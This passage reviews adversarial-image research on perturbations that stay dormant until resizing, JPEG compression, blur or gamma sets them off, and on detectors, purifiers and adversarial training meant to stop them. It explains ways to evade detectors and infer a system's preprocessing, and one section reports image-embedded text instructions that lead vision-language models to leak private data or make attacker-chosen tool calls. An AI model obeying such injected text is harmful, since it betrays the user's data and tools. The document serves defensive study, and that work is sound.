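*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (Vacanti and Van Looveren, 2020) replaced squeezing with an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds an image from them. The autoencoder was trained to preserve the classifier's output rather than the picture, so the rebuilt image can look like noise. The classifier should give an attacked image different answers before and after rebuilding. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the detector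 scored an attacked image higher than a clean one 93% of the time for one strong attack and 89% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A detector in front of the preprocessing

Zou and colleagues ran this autoencoder detector on their images before any resizing or compression. Up to 89.2% of the images passed as clean, which they reported as about four times the rate for established attacks. They had not tailored the images to the detector, because they assumed an attacker who doesn't know which one the victim uses.

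The detector compares the image with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, but reconstructing an image differs from resizing or compressing it. The autoencoder's training does not require it to remove the fine detail that hides the attack. If that detail still hides the attack after reconstruction, the model gives both versions the correct label and the detector finds no conflict.

Filter and spectrum checks built for image-scaling attacks also showed nothing unusual, though Zou and colleagues gave only example pictures and no detection rates. The result is unsurprising, because those checks are designed to detect a second picture hidden in a regular grid of pixels, and these images contain none.

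A detector that inspects one version of an image might still work if it were trained to measure excess fine detail. The hiding part gives the finished images more fine detail than clean ones have, and the spectrum check doesn't measure this excess. However, sharpened or grainy photographs also contain a lot of fine detail and could cause false alarms.

Another possible check is to have a second model label the image and compare the result with a known label, as someone screening a training collection could do. On average, adversarially trained models gave the correct label to over 84% of the perturbed images, a higher share than ordinary models did. The more robust models were worse at this check because small perturbations affect their labels less, and the check detects a perturbation only when the label is wrong.

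All these results are for images before preprocessing. Zou and colleagues report none for a detector placed after it. Such a detector would examine images close to those that carry only the attacking part, and models labelled just 7.2% of those correctly. Such images are in effect ordinary adversarial examples, a kind that the autoencoder detector caught far more often.

Moving the detector takes almost no effort when one organisation runs both the detector and the model, but it is harder when different organisations run them. The curator of a public image collection may screen a picture at full size, and hundreds of users may later shrink it in different ways. A photo service can check an upload but doesn't know whether a viewer will zoom in on it or brighten it. In those cases the detector has to create the transformed versions itself.

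### Choosing which settings to compare

A perturbation that is dormant at one setting and active at another necessarily makes the model give different answers at the two settings. A detector can therefore find it by comparing the model's answers across settings, provided it tries one at which the perturbation is active. An adversarial image built to survive every transform produces the same wrong answer throughout, so this comparison would miss it.

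When a system's preprocessing is known, a detector needs only to compare the model's answers to the image before and after preprocessing. The two answers must differ if the first is right and the second is wrong. The model must accept images at their original size, which many convolutional networks do but vision transformers often don't. This comparison should expose the perturbations of Zou and colleagues especially easily, because they become active at almost any JPEG quality or image size. Zou and colleagues mention feature squeezing as an example of a detector their images must pass, but the detector they tested used the autoencoder.

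When the later transform is unknown, the detector has to guess. Suppose a perturbation is active only at JPEG qualities 19, 20 and 21, and the detector tries ten different qualities chosen at random from 1 to 100. The probability that it tries at least one of the three is

1 − (90 · 89 · 88) / (100 · 99 · 98) ≈ 0.27

The detector would need to try 21 randomly chosen qualities for a better than even chance of finding the perturbation, and 63 for a 95% chance. If it instead tries every third quality (3, 6, 9 and so on up to 99), it needs only 33 to be sure of testing at least one of any three neighbouring values. But an attacker who knows this could make the perturbation active only at quality 20, and the detector would miss it every time.

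Real perturbations are probably easier to detect than the one in this example. Tan and colleagues optimised perturbations for ranges of settings, such as JPEG qualities 19 to 21, and found that they also worked somewhat outside those ranges. The effect was most sensitive to the exact setting for scaling and JPEG compression, and changed more gradually with blur and gamma. To keep the active range narrow, an attacker would have to add neighbouring settings to the list and pair them with the true label, but the attack succeeds less often as the list grows. A narrow range also makes the attack less useful, because it works only if someone happens to choose one of those settings.

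Wide ranges are much easier to sample. Tan and colleagues made perturbations that hide objects from detection models when someone brightens a picture with a gamma value between 0.5 and 0.9. Within that range, the perturbations hid 89.1% of objects from YOLOv3, while the model still found 91.8% of them in the range meant to be safe. A detector that tried five random gamma values between 0.5 and 2 would have a 79% chance of choosing at least one in the active range.

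Combining transforms makes the search much larger. Three transforms with 20 settings each give 8,000 combinations, or 48,000 if their order matters. If a perturbation needs all three transforms and works at three neighbouring settings of each, it is active for 27 of the 8,000 combinations, and ten random tries would find one of them about 3% of the time. Tan and colleagues triggered their perturbations with one transform at a time, so it is unclear how reliably an attacker could make one depend on three. Their method would allow it, since it requires only a sequence of operations that gradients can pass through. Trying all 8,000 combinations would show whether any of them activates a perturbation in a single image, but this would hardly be practical for a service that receives millions of images.

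### False alarms on clean photographs

More comparisons also cause more false alarms, because transforms change the model's answer to many clean images. Tan and colleagues took clean images that these three models all labelled correctly, then measured the models' accuracy on them after transforms. The percentage labelled wrongly, which is 100 minus the accuracy, is the share of clean images that a detector would wrongly reject if it flagged every changed label.

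| Transform | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half size | 30.8 | 70.7 | 10.9 |
| One and a half times the size | 9.6 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Blur width 0.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Blur width 3.0 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 14.1 |
| Gamma 0.5 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 5.6 |
| Gamma 2.0 | 9.3 | 19.4 | 8.2 |
| JPEG quality 20 | 21.8 | 31.1 | 18.3 |
| JPEG quality 80 | 10.5 | 22.0 | 8.8 |

If one image in 1,000 carried a perturbation, a detector that compared ResNet50's predictions at half size would raise about 308 false alarms for every real one. Adding more settings can only increase the number of false alarms, since the detector rejects an image if any comparison disagrees.

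If the defender tests only mild transforms, such as a slight blur, an attacker would choose a harsh one as the trigger. Harsh transforms often change the labels of clean images too, so a changed label is weak evidence of a perturbation.

A detector could also ignore small changes in the probabilities and reject an image only if the score is high, but the label can change even when the score is low. If the model's probability for the true label falls from 51% to 49%, and its probability for a wrong label rises from 49% to 51%, the answer changes but the score is only 0.04.

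Vacanti and Van Looveren also tested an attacker who knew both the classifier and the autoencoder and tried to make the classifier mislabel the rebuilt image. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded almost every time, yet the classifier still labelled 90.6% of the attacked images correctly before rebuilding, compared with 93.2% of clean ones. In effect, the perturbation was dormant until the autoencoder rebuilt the image.

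Although the detector used the right comparison, it scored these images above clean ones only 77% of the time, compared with 93% when the attacker did not know about the autoencoder. For the other strong attack, the figure fell from 89% to 73%. This is probably because these attacks find changes just large enough to alter the label, which leaves the two sets of probabilities fairly similar. The attacker was not trying to lower the detector's score, so an attack designed to do that might evade detection more often.

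### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors have often looked strong until someone designed an attack against them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and bypassed all of them. Some failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers had been wrong to think certain properties were typical of adversarial examples.

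Feature squeezing had a similar history. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% detection accuracy against fixed attacks, on a test set that was half clean and half adversarial. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues then built adversarial images that kept their wrong label after squeezing. They also made the model's probabilities similar with and without squeezing, so that the difference stayed below the detection threshold.

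An attacker with a transform-triggered perturbation can copy this approach by adding the detector's settings to the list and pairing each with the true label. The detector then gets the correct label at every setting it tests, while the perturbation remains active at other settings. This is harder if the detector chooses its settings at random for each image, because the attacker must then keep the perturbation dormant across most of the range.

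An attacker cannot hide a dormant perturbation from a detector that compares the original image with the exact version the model will use. The system is still exposed to ordinary adversarial examples, because the attacker can give up dormancy and send an image that the model mislabels both before and after preprocessing.

The closest thing to an adaptive test of comparing an image across sizes is a single round of attacks adapted to ScaleGuard. ScaleGuard still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it looks for readable words, and a perturbation that changes a classifier's label doesn't produce any.

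### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a more general limit. A detector in this proof is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on an image x within a budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same label or refuses. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust within ε/2. Given an image x̂ that may carry a perturbation, the classifier works as follows:

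1. Run the detector on x̂, and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it refuses, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. The new classifier fails on no larger a share of images than the detector does. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust within ε.

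The proof does not account for the computation the search requires, which is far too much for a neural network and a full-size image, so the resulting classifier has no practical use. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of training data than by a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. If a detector appears to do much better than the best classifiers at half the budget, either it is a breakthrough in classification or, more likely, it has not yet been tested against a strong enough attack.

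Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. One detector's results implied at least 76% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 10/255, when the best available classifier managed 30% at 5/255. Feature squeezing was also among the 12, at 67% or more against the best classifier's 54%, under a different norm. By contrast, methods with proven robustness fitted the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best proven detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the best proven classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

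Tramèr's argument extends to transforms, which Tramèr does not discuss, if ε limits the perturbation to the image the attacker sends. Suppose a detector rejects every perturbed image within ε that would cause an error at any transform setting in a chosen range, and accepts clean images that the model labels correctly throughout that range. For any one setting, the detector, transform and model together form a detector of the kind in the proof. The theorem then gives a classifier robust within ε/2. Apart from the computation needed for the search, catching every dormant perturbation within Zou and colleagues' 16/255 budget would therefore be at least as hard as classifying images correctly under every perturbation of up to 8/255.

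The proof covers both a detector placed after fixed preprocessing and one that compares many transformed copies, since each is still a function of the image received. It does not cover an attacker who transforms the image before sending it and counts only the added perturbation against the budget. Brightening alone can change every pixel by more than 16 levels, so the possible images no longer lie within a fixed distance of the original. The proof also excludes adversarial patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which is not the kind of distance the proof needs.

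The theorem also concerns detectors that must catch every perturbation within the budget. Catching the images that one known attack produces can be far easier, and a detector placed after preprocessing may well catch those from Zou and colleagues' attack.

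## Do input transformations remove the perturbation or set it off?

A system can alter every image before classifying it, rather than deciding which images to reject. This defence, called an input transformation, is meant to destroy any perturbation. It relies on adversarial images being fragile, like OpenAI's cat picture, which was classified correctly once it was slightly enlarged.

Transforming an image to remove a transform-triggered perturbation may instead activate it. In tests, simple transforms have done little against such perturbations. In one study, regenerating the image with a diffusion model stopped about half of the attacks, but attackers who prepare for that defence can defeat it almost completely.

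### Five ways to alter an image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transforms on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier. The first two are JPEG compression at quality 75 and cutting each colour channel to 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels instead of 256. The third classifies 30 random crops of the image and averages the predictions. The fourth, total variation minimisation, discards about half of the pixel values at random and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest. The fifth, image quilting, replaces every 5-by-5 patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches, so the classifier never receives a pixel from the attacked image.

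Without a defence, four established attacks fooled the classifier almost every time. Averaging over crops restored the correct label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, compared with 76% accuracy on clean images. Total variation minimisation and quilting restored 30% to 40%. The best defence in the study stopped 60% of attacks when the attacker had the model's weights and 90% when the attacker did not.

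Neither attacker knew about the defence. Guo and colleagues expected quilting and total variation minimisation to also work against informed attackers, because both methods make random choices and block gradients.

### When JPEG compression is the trigger

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient c that gives its strength. To save space, JPEG rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step q:

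c′ = q · round(c / q)

The steps are larger for fine patterns and at lower quality settings. In the standard table for brightness, the step at quality 50 is 11 for the broadest horizontal wave and 99 for the finest checkerboard. At quality 95, the two steps are 1 and 10.

Suppose a clean block has a broad coefficient of 22 and a fine coefficient of 0. Suppose also that a simple classifier scores a block as the change in its broad coefficient minus half the change in its fine one, and mislabels the block when the score exceeds 5.

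An ordinary attacker lowers the fine coefficient by 30, which gives a score of 15 and a wrong label. Compression at quality 50 rounds −30 to 0 and restores the right label. An attacker who wants a dormant perturbation raises the broad coefficient by 11 to change the label and the fine one by 30 to hide that change. The score is 11 − 15 = −4, so the label is right. The same compression keeps the broad coefficient at 33, because 33 is a multiple of 11, but rounds the fine one to 0. The score rises to 11 and the label becomes wrong.

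| Perturbation | As received | After JPEG at quality 50 | After JPEG at quality 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 (wrong label) | 0 (right label) | 15 (wrong label) |
| Dormant | −4 (right label) | 11 (wrong label) | −4 (right label) |

The dormant perturbation changes each pixel by at most 10 levels, well within the limit of 16 that Zou and colleagues allow. The same compression that repairs the first image activates the perturbation in the second, so a defender who doesn't know which kind of image has arrived can't predict what compression will do.

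Compressing the image again at quality 50 changes nothing, because both coefficients are already multiples of their steps. Adding this compression as a defence therefore helps little if the system already applies it to every upload, and would supply the trigger if the system did not compress images before.

Real classifiers are far more complicated, but Tan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that known JPEG settings are reliable triggers. A defender who always compresses at a published quality, such as the 75 that Guo and colleagues used, lets an attacker prepare for that setting.

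### What the direct tests measured

Tan and colleagues also tested their attack against defences on ResNet50, at a budget of 8/255. The defences included JPEG compression, a learned denoiser called HGD, and a purifier, which is a network trained to strip perturbations from images. They compared their attack with BPA, an existing attack meant to transfer to unfamiliar models. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent. The last column shows how often ResNet50 mislabels clean images after the transform alone, averaged over the three main settings.

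| Attack | JPEG | HGD denoiser | Purifier | Clean images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 22.5 | 24.0 | 14.1 | – |
| Scaling | 34.9 | 56.2 | 39.7 | 13.5 |
| Blur | 57.8 | 57.7 | 52.4 | 17.9 |
| Gamma | 52.3 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 5.7 |

Without a defence, the untargeted scaling and blur attacks succeeded on ResNet50 in 88% to 99.9% of cases, so the defences stopped a good share of them. Tan and colleagues conclude that their attack can bypass existing defences and outperforms BPA.

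The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each figure is an average over settings, and at the harshest settings (half size and a blur width of 3.0) ResNet50 mislabels more than a quarter of clean images. JPEG compression also causes errors, from 10.5% of clean images at quality 80 to 21.8% at quality 20. Resizing and compression together could account for most of the 34.9% success rate against JPEG. The gamma results are stronger evidence, because changing the brightness causes few errors by itself. Even if JPEG at quality 20 added its full 21.8%, the brightness change and compression together would explain only about half of the 52.3% success rate.

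The comparison with BPA is also uneven. Tan and colleagues computed their own perturbations with full access to ResNet50, whereas BPA's strength is attacking models the attacker can't inspect. They do not say whether the BPA images also went through the resizing, blurring and brightness changes.

A more basic limitation is that these perturbations were probably never dormant. In their untargeted attacks, Tan and colleagues push the image away from its true label at every listed setting, including those that leave the image unchanged (full size for scaling and original brightness for gamma). That makes the attack close to expectation over transformation. In the test, three defences only partly removed such a perturbation. The test does not show whether a defence would activate a dormant one. It also omits the most relevant case, a JPEG-triggered perturbation against JPEG compression.

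Zou and colleagues tested eight defences with their larger budget of 16/255: reducing colour levels, random resizing and padding, two JPEG-based methods, the HGD denoiser, an entry from a 2017 defence competition, and two diffusion-based purifiers, DiffPure and OSCP. The attack succeeded in 85% to 99% of cases against most defences, but in 48% to 61% against DiffPure and 53% to 61% against OSCP.

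Zou and colleagues attribute the attack's success against HGD to the low frequency of the attacking part of the perturbation, since denoisers mainly remove fine detail. The same explanation fits the other simple defences, because compression, small changes of size and coarser colours all leave the broad variations in an image largely intact. The attacker also trained the perturbation to survive random resizing and compression. The attack still succeeded more than 89% of the time when Zou and colleagues cropped, padded, filtered, sharpened or normalised the images, or raised their contrast, before the usual resizing and compression.

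Zou and colleagues measure attack success on images that have already been preprocessed, so in this test too the perturbation was probably active before the defence was applied. Their results mainly show how hard the attacking part is to remove. The attacker also did not know the defence, so the lower success rates against the two diffusion purifiers give an optimistic estimate of how well they protect.

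### Attackers who plan for the transform

In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues published general methods for attacking input transformations, which dealt with both obstacles that Guo and colleagues had relied on. The first is that an attacker needs gradients, and operations such as rounding don't provide useful ones, because a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. The attacker can run the real transform t when computing the model's answer, but substitute a smooth approximation t̃ when computing the gradient. If the transform changes the image only slightly, the approximation can be t̃(x) = x.

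Randomness is the second obstacle, because a perturbation that works for one random draw may fail for the next. Here the attacker averages the gradient over many draws θ₁, …, θₙ:

∇ ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇_δ L( f(t(x + δ; θ_i)), y )

This is expectation over transformation again, with the defender's random settings in place of the camera's or the website's.

A defence can still look strong if the attacker applies these methods badly. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-examined Barrage of Random Transforms, a defence that applies a random sequence of operations such as blurring, rotation, compression and colour changes. The defence's inventors had reported robust accuracy 24 times higher than that of earlier defences. Their attack on it computed gradients through small neural networks trained to imitate the transforms.

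Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it at 16/255. The defence classified 88.1% of clean images correctly. The attack reduced this to 52.3% when it used the imitation networks, to 36.5% when it treated every transform as leaving the image unchanged, and to 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed and the imitation networks elsewhere.

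The imitation networks failed partly because of their design. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much farther in a 224-pixel image. They were trained on untransformed images, but during an attack most of the networks received images that earlier transforms had already altered. One bad approximation in a sequence can also spoil the gradient for the whole sequence.

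To make the defence as strong as they could, Sitawarin and colleagues kept only transforms with usable gradients and tuned their strengths automatically for robustness. The improved defence kept 70.8% accuracy against the standard averaging attack and 85.5% against AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. They then changed the attack's loss and optimiser to cope better with noisy gradients, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy fell much less, from 33.8% under the standard attack to 29.9% under the new one. A high score under a standard attack is therefore poor evidence that a random defence works, especially on larger images.

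### When a random setting helps

Random transforms remain useful against an attacker who has prepared for one particular setting. Suppose a perturbation works at scales between 0.45 and 0.55, and the system has always scaled its images by 0.5. If the system instead picks a scale between 0.4 and 1.0 at random for each image, the attack works only one time in six.

An attacker who can resend the image will eventually succeed. The chance of at least one success in ten submissions is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. To counter this, the defender can classify 11 copies at independently chosen scales and return the most common label. If the model is right whenever the perturbation is dormant, the attack needs the perturbation to be active in at least 6 of the 11 copies, which happens about 0.5% of the time. Voting works best against narrow triggers, which are hard to detect but are set off in few of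 the copies.

This protection depends on several conditions:

- The random range must be much wider than the range in which the perturbation is active. Changing the JPEG quality at random would do little against Zou and colleagues' perturbations, which work at almost any quality.
- The model must stay accurate throughout the range. Including harsh settings such as half size costs accuracy even when nobody attacks.
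- The random transform must replace the predictable one. If a system resizes an image at random and then always shrinks it to 224 pixels, the last step can still remove the fine detail that hides the attack.
- The attacker must not have optimised over the whole range. Knowing which settings are possible is enough for that, without knowing which one the system will choose.

An attacker who optimises over the whole range of transform settings gives up dormancy at those settings, but the perturbation can still be dormant in the original image, which is enough to pass a detector placed before the preprocessing. The attacker can also average over random defences without extra queries to the target. Gao and colleagues did this by simulating the defences on their own computer, although the random filter still withstood their attack.

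Keeping the preprocessing secret protects a system less than randomising it. Zou and colleagues describe how an attacker can work out a system's preprocessing by sending it test images. For each candidate operation, the attacker makes a set of dormant images that the operation should trigger and sends them along with the clean originals. If the system labels the two sets differently more than half the time, it probably uses that operation. The attacker picks the candidate with the most disagreement, and can repeat the procedure with more specific candidates to identify the algorithm. Random settings would make the more specific candidates harder to tell apart, but the attacker might still learn that the system compresses or resizes its images.

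### Regenerating the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, which its developers published in 2022, uses such a model to clean an image. It first mixes the image with noise,

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α lies between 0 and 1, and then lets the model remove the noise. The noise should drown the perturbation, and the model should rebuild a natural photograph of the same scene.

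Suppose α is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 57 of the 255 levels, while a perturbation of 16 levels shrinks to about 14, so the noise easily hides the perturbation in a single pixel. But if the perturbation pushes all 256 pixels of a 16-by-16 area in the same direction, their average still moves by 14 levels, while the standard deviation of the noise in that average is only about 3.6 levels (57/16). Broad patterns can therefore survive noise that hides fine ones. This may be why Zou and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations still worked about half the time against DiffPure.

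Testing such a defence properly is difficult because the attacker needs gradients through a long chain of denoising steps and must average them over the random noise. DiffPure's developers computed gradients for the whole process using a memory-saving approximation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that test because the approximation depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) also found the existing tests insufficient and proposed using exact gradients, many noise samples and more attack steps.

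Earlier tests also purified each finished adversarial image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, pointed out that this understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification of an image has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten fails is about 65%. Researchers now often report worst-case robustness, which counts an image as safe only if it is classified correctly after every one of several purifications.

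In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) combined this stricter measure with corrected gradients. They found errors in all the earlier programs for computing exact gradients through purification. Some programs used slightly different time steps for the gradient than for purification. Others left out part of the gradient for purifiers that start from pure noise and use the received image only as guidance, which left the attacker with almost no information about how to change the image. With these errors fixed, worst-case robustness fell below 17.19%.

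Kassis and colleagues also dispute the theory behind the defence. Purification should be safe if its output always resembles a natural image of the same scene, but that requires perfect denoising, and the denoiser is a neural network with weaknesses of its own. They proved that an attacker who backpropagates the classifier's loss through the purifier is in effect steering the denoiser towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The proof describes what the attack optimises but does not guarantee success, so the main evidence against purification is experimental.

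Voting also gave partial protection against perturbations within the usual budgets when Kassis and colleagues classified several purified copies of each image and took the majority label. Voting can overcome a perturbation that fools the classifier in 10% of purifications, but at 60%, a majority vote over 11 copies would be wrong about three times in four.

Kassis and colleagues reached such rates by adapting a watermark-removal method to spread smooth, low-frequency changes over many neighbouring pixels. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this reduced robustness to about 0% even with voting. They limited the perturbation by a measure of visual similarity rather than by the largest pixel change, so the result isn't directly comparable with figures for 8/255 or 16/255.

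*TARO* (2026) confirmed the collapse for a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with 0.0% accuracy in three trials on 64 images. *TARO*'s own purifier did substantially better against the same attack and against images made to fool DiffPure. But its designers tested it themselves on a small sample, and purifiers have often seemed robust until someone else attacked them.

Worst-case figures can make a purifier look weaker than it is, because its random noise sometimes causes errors even on clean images. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes this problem in an attack on a simplified purifier with nine denoising steps. The attack started from 64 correctly classified images, and after 100 rounds worst-case robustness was 14.1%, or 9 images. Without the same measure for clean images, it is hard to know how many of the 55 failures the perturbation caused.

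The most reliable benefit of diffusion purification may be that it forces the attacker to use more computation. The attack in *Keep It Real* ran for two days on two A100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. That is about an hour and a half of processor time per image, whereas Tan and colleagues needed 2.6 seconds on an old consumer card. The defender also needs more computation, since every image has to go through the diffusion model, attacked or not.

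All these attacks aimed for a wrong answer after purification, without requiring the right answer before it. An attacker could add that requirement by treating purification as another transform in Tan and colleagues' method. The attacker would need to average over the random noise, but the noise would not rule out the attack. Attacks on Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder defence have already done something similar, leaving most images correctly classified until the autoencoder rebuilt them.

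### Image processing and vision-language models

The attacks that work best on vision-language models have little in common with pixel-level perturbations. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models reveal private data or call a tool with attacker-chosen arguments while the user was asking for something unrelated. Two existing methods that compute a perturbation on known models and transfer it to the target never succeeded on either open or commercial models. Chen and colleagues suggest that forcing one exact output is much harder with a language model, which can produce an enormous number of different texts, than with a classifier, which has a fixed list of possible answers.

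Writing a line of text at the top of the image worked far better. The line is an instruction to begin the response with a particular string, such as the exact text of a tool call. Another language model rewords the line until the attack succeeds. The success rate was at least 82% on open models and at least 47% on commercial ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Ordinary written instructions to abandon the user's task had a success rate of at most 18% on the commercial models.

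Image processing is poorly suited to stopping this attack, because the harmful part is readable text. Blurring and compression also failed against the text that Zhao and colleagues hid in textured scenes. An agent that reads receipts and screenshots must be able to read small print, so a transform mild enough to keep it legible will usually keep the attacker's text legible too.

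## Does adversarial training protect a model?

A defender can change the model instead of rejecting or altering images. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model while it learns and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. This helps against transform-triggered perturbations, but in one direct test the trained models' predictions still changed after a transform for 29% to 79% of images. In theory, ordinary adversarial training is enough when a transform doesn't enlarge the perturbation and the model is also robust on transformed clean images. The second condition is harder to meet.

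### What the training minimises

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights w to lower its average loss on a collection of photographs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each photograph:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f_w(x + δ), y )

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent, this time pushing the image away from its true label. With ten steps, each update of the weights takes about eleven passes through the model instead of one. Adversarial training also usually makes the model less accurate on clean images.

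In this formula, x + δ is the image that enters the network, after any preprocessing. A transform-triggered perturbation has to fit its budget earlier, in the image the attacker sends, and a transform with some setting θ from a range Θ then acts on it. The objective that matches this threat is

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, θ ∈ Θ} L( f_w(T(x + δ; θ)), y )

The formula needs no separate condition for dormancy. Requiring a perturbation to be dormant at some settings only limits which perturbations the attacker can choose, so a model that answers correctly for every δ and θ is also safe from dormant ones.

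Adversarial training takes more computation when the defender knows less about the transform. If a system always shrinks images with the same routine to the same size, Θ has one member, and the defender can run the usual attack through that routine with little extra computation. If the setting is unknown, the defender has to search for the worst one. Trying 20 settings with ten attack steps each takes about 200 passes per update, compared with eleven for a single known setting.

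Picking one random setting for each image takes less computation, but it lowers the average loss over the settings rather than the worst. A model that fails at one setting in 20 can still have a low average loss, and an attacker can choose that one setting as the trigger.

### How much a transform can enlarge a perturbation

Suppose a transform enlarges the difference between two images by at most a factor K, known as a Lipschitz constant. Then

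‖T(x + δ; θ) − T(x; θ)‖∞ ≤ K · ‖δ‖∞ ≤ K · ε

The image that reaches the network is therefore within Kε of the transformed clean image. If the model gives the correct label to every image within that distance, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error at setting θ. Ordinary adversarial training aims for this kind of robustness, but around untransformed photographs.

Resizing and blurring compute each output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels. If no input pixel changes by more than ε, no output pixel changes by more than Kε, where K is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In area averaging, bilinear resizing and Gaussian blur, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so K is 1. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies a single pixel, so its K is also 1, even though it is the routine most exposed to image-scaling attacks.

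Bicubic resizing uses some negative weights, which keep edges sharp. For an output pixel that falls halfway between two input pixels, the common version of the kernel, with a coefficient of −0.5, gives four pixels in a row the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. These add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.25. The routine does the same vertically, so K is 1.25², or about 1.56. An attacker gets the full enlargement by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Some libraries use a coefficient of −0.75, which raises K to about 1.89.

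The effect of gamma correction on a perturbation depends on the pixel's brightness. With γ = 0.5, a black pixel that the attacker raises by 8 levels ends up at 255 · √(8/255), or about 45. The same change to a mid-grey pixel of 128 shrinks to less than 6 levels. Smaller changes to a black pixel grow by even larger factors (one level becomes 16), so no single K covers every case. With γ = 2, changes grow most in bright areas, by a factor approaching 2.

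| Transform | Factor K | Largest result of an 8-level change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, bilinear or area resizing; Gaussian blur | 1 | 8 levels |
| Bicubic resizing, coefficient −0.5 | 1.56 | 12.5 levels |
| Bicubic resizing, coefficient −0.75 | 1.89 | 15.1 levels |
| Gamma 2.0 | 2 | 15.7 levels |
| Gamma 0.5 | no finite value | 45.2 levels |
| JPEG compression | no finite value | depends on the rounding |

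Rounding the output to whole pixel values can add up to one level to these figures.

JPEG compression has no such factor because it rounds in much larger steps. At quality 50, the step for the finest checkerboard pattern is 99, so the compressor rounds a coefficient of 49 down to 0 and one of 50 up to 99. Changing four pixels by one level each can push the coefficient from 49 past the threshold at 49.5. The compressor then rounds it to 99 instead of 0, which shifts some pixels by about 24 levels. Most coefficients aren't this close to a threshold, so compression usually amplifies changes much less, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

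A perturbation can become active without growing. In the earlier example with two neighbouring pixels, averaging reduced the largest change from 12 levels to 4, but the remaining change was the harmful part.

### Why a factor of 1 is not enough

The bound requires the model to be robust around the transformed clean image T(x; θ). A model can be robust around the original photograph x and label T(x; θ) correctly, yet have no margin of robustness around T(x; θ).

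Suppose a classifier looks for two kinds of evidence that a picture shows a cat. One is a sharp detail, such as whiskers, with strength 1. The other is many faint, broad cues with an average strength of 0.1. The classifier adds half the strength of the sharp detail to the average strength of the broad cues and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The attacker can change every cue by up to 0.2. A blur erases the sharp detail but leaves the broad cues unchanged.

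| Image | Sharp detail | Broad cues | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | cat |
| Perturbed | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | cat |
| Blurred | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | cat |
| Perturbed, then blurred | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | not a cat |

This classifier withstands every permitted perturbation of the clean image, and it also withstands the blur on its own. It fails only when the two are combined, even though the blur does not enlarge the perturbation. Testing it against perturbations and transforms separately would not reveal this weakness.

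A trainer can close this gap by transforming each clean photograph first and then attacking the result with a budget of Kε. For any image, the loss that this attack looks for is at least as large as the one in the joint objective:

max_{θ, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L( f(T(x + δ; θ)), y ) ≤ max_{θ, ‖η‖∞ ≤ Kε} L( f(T(x; θ) + η), y )

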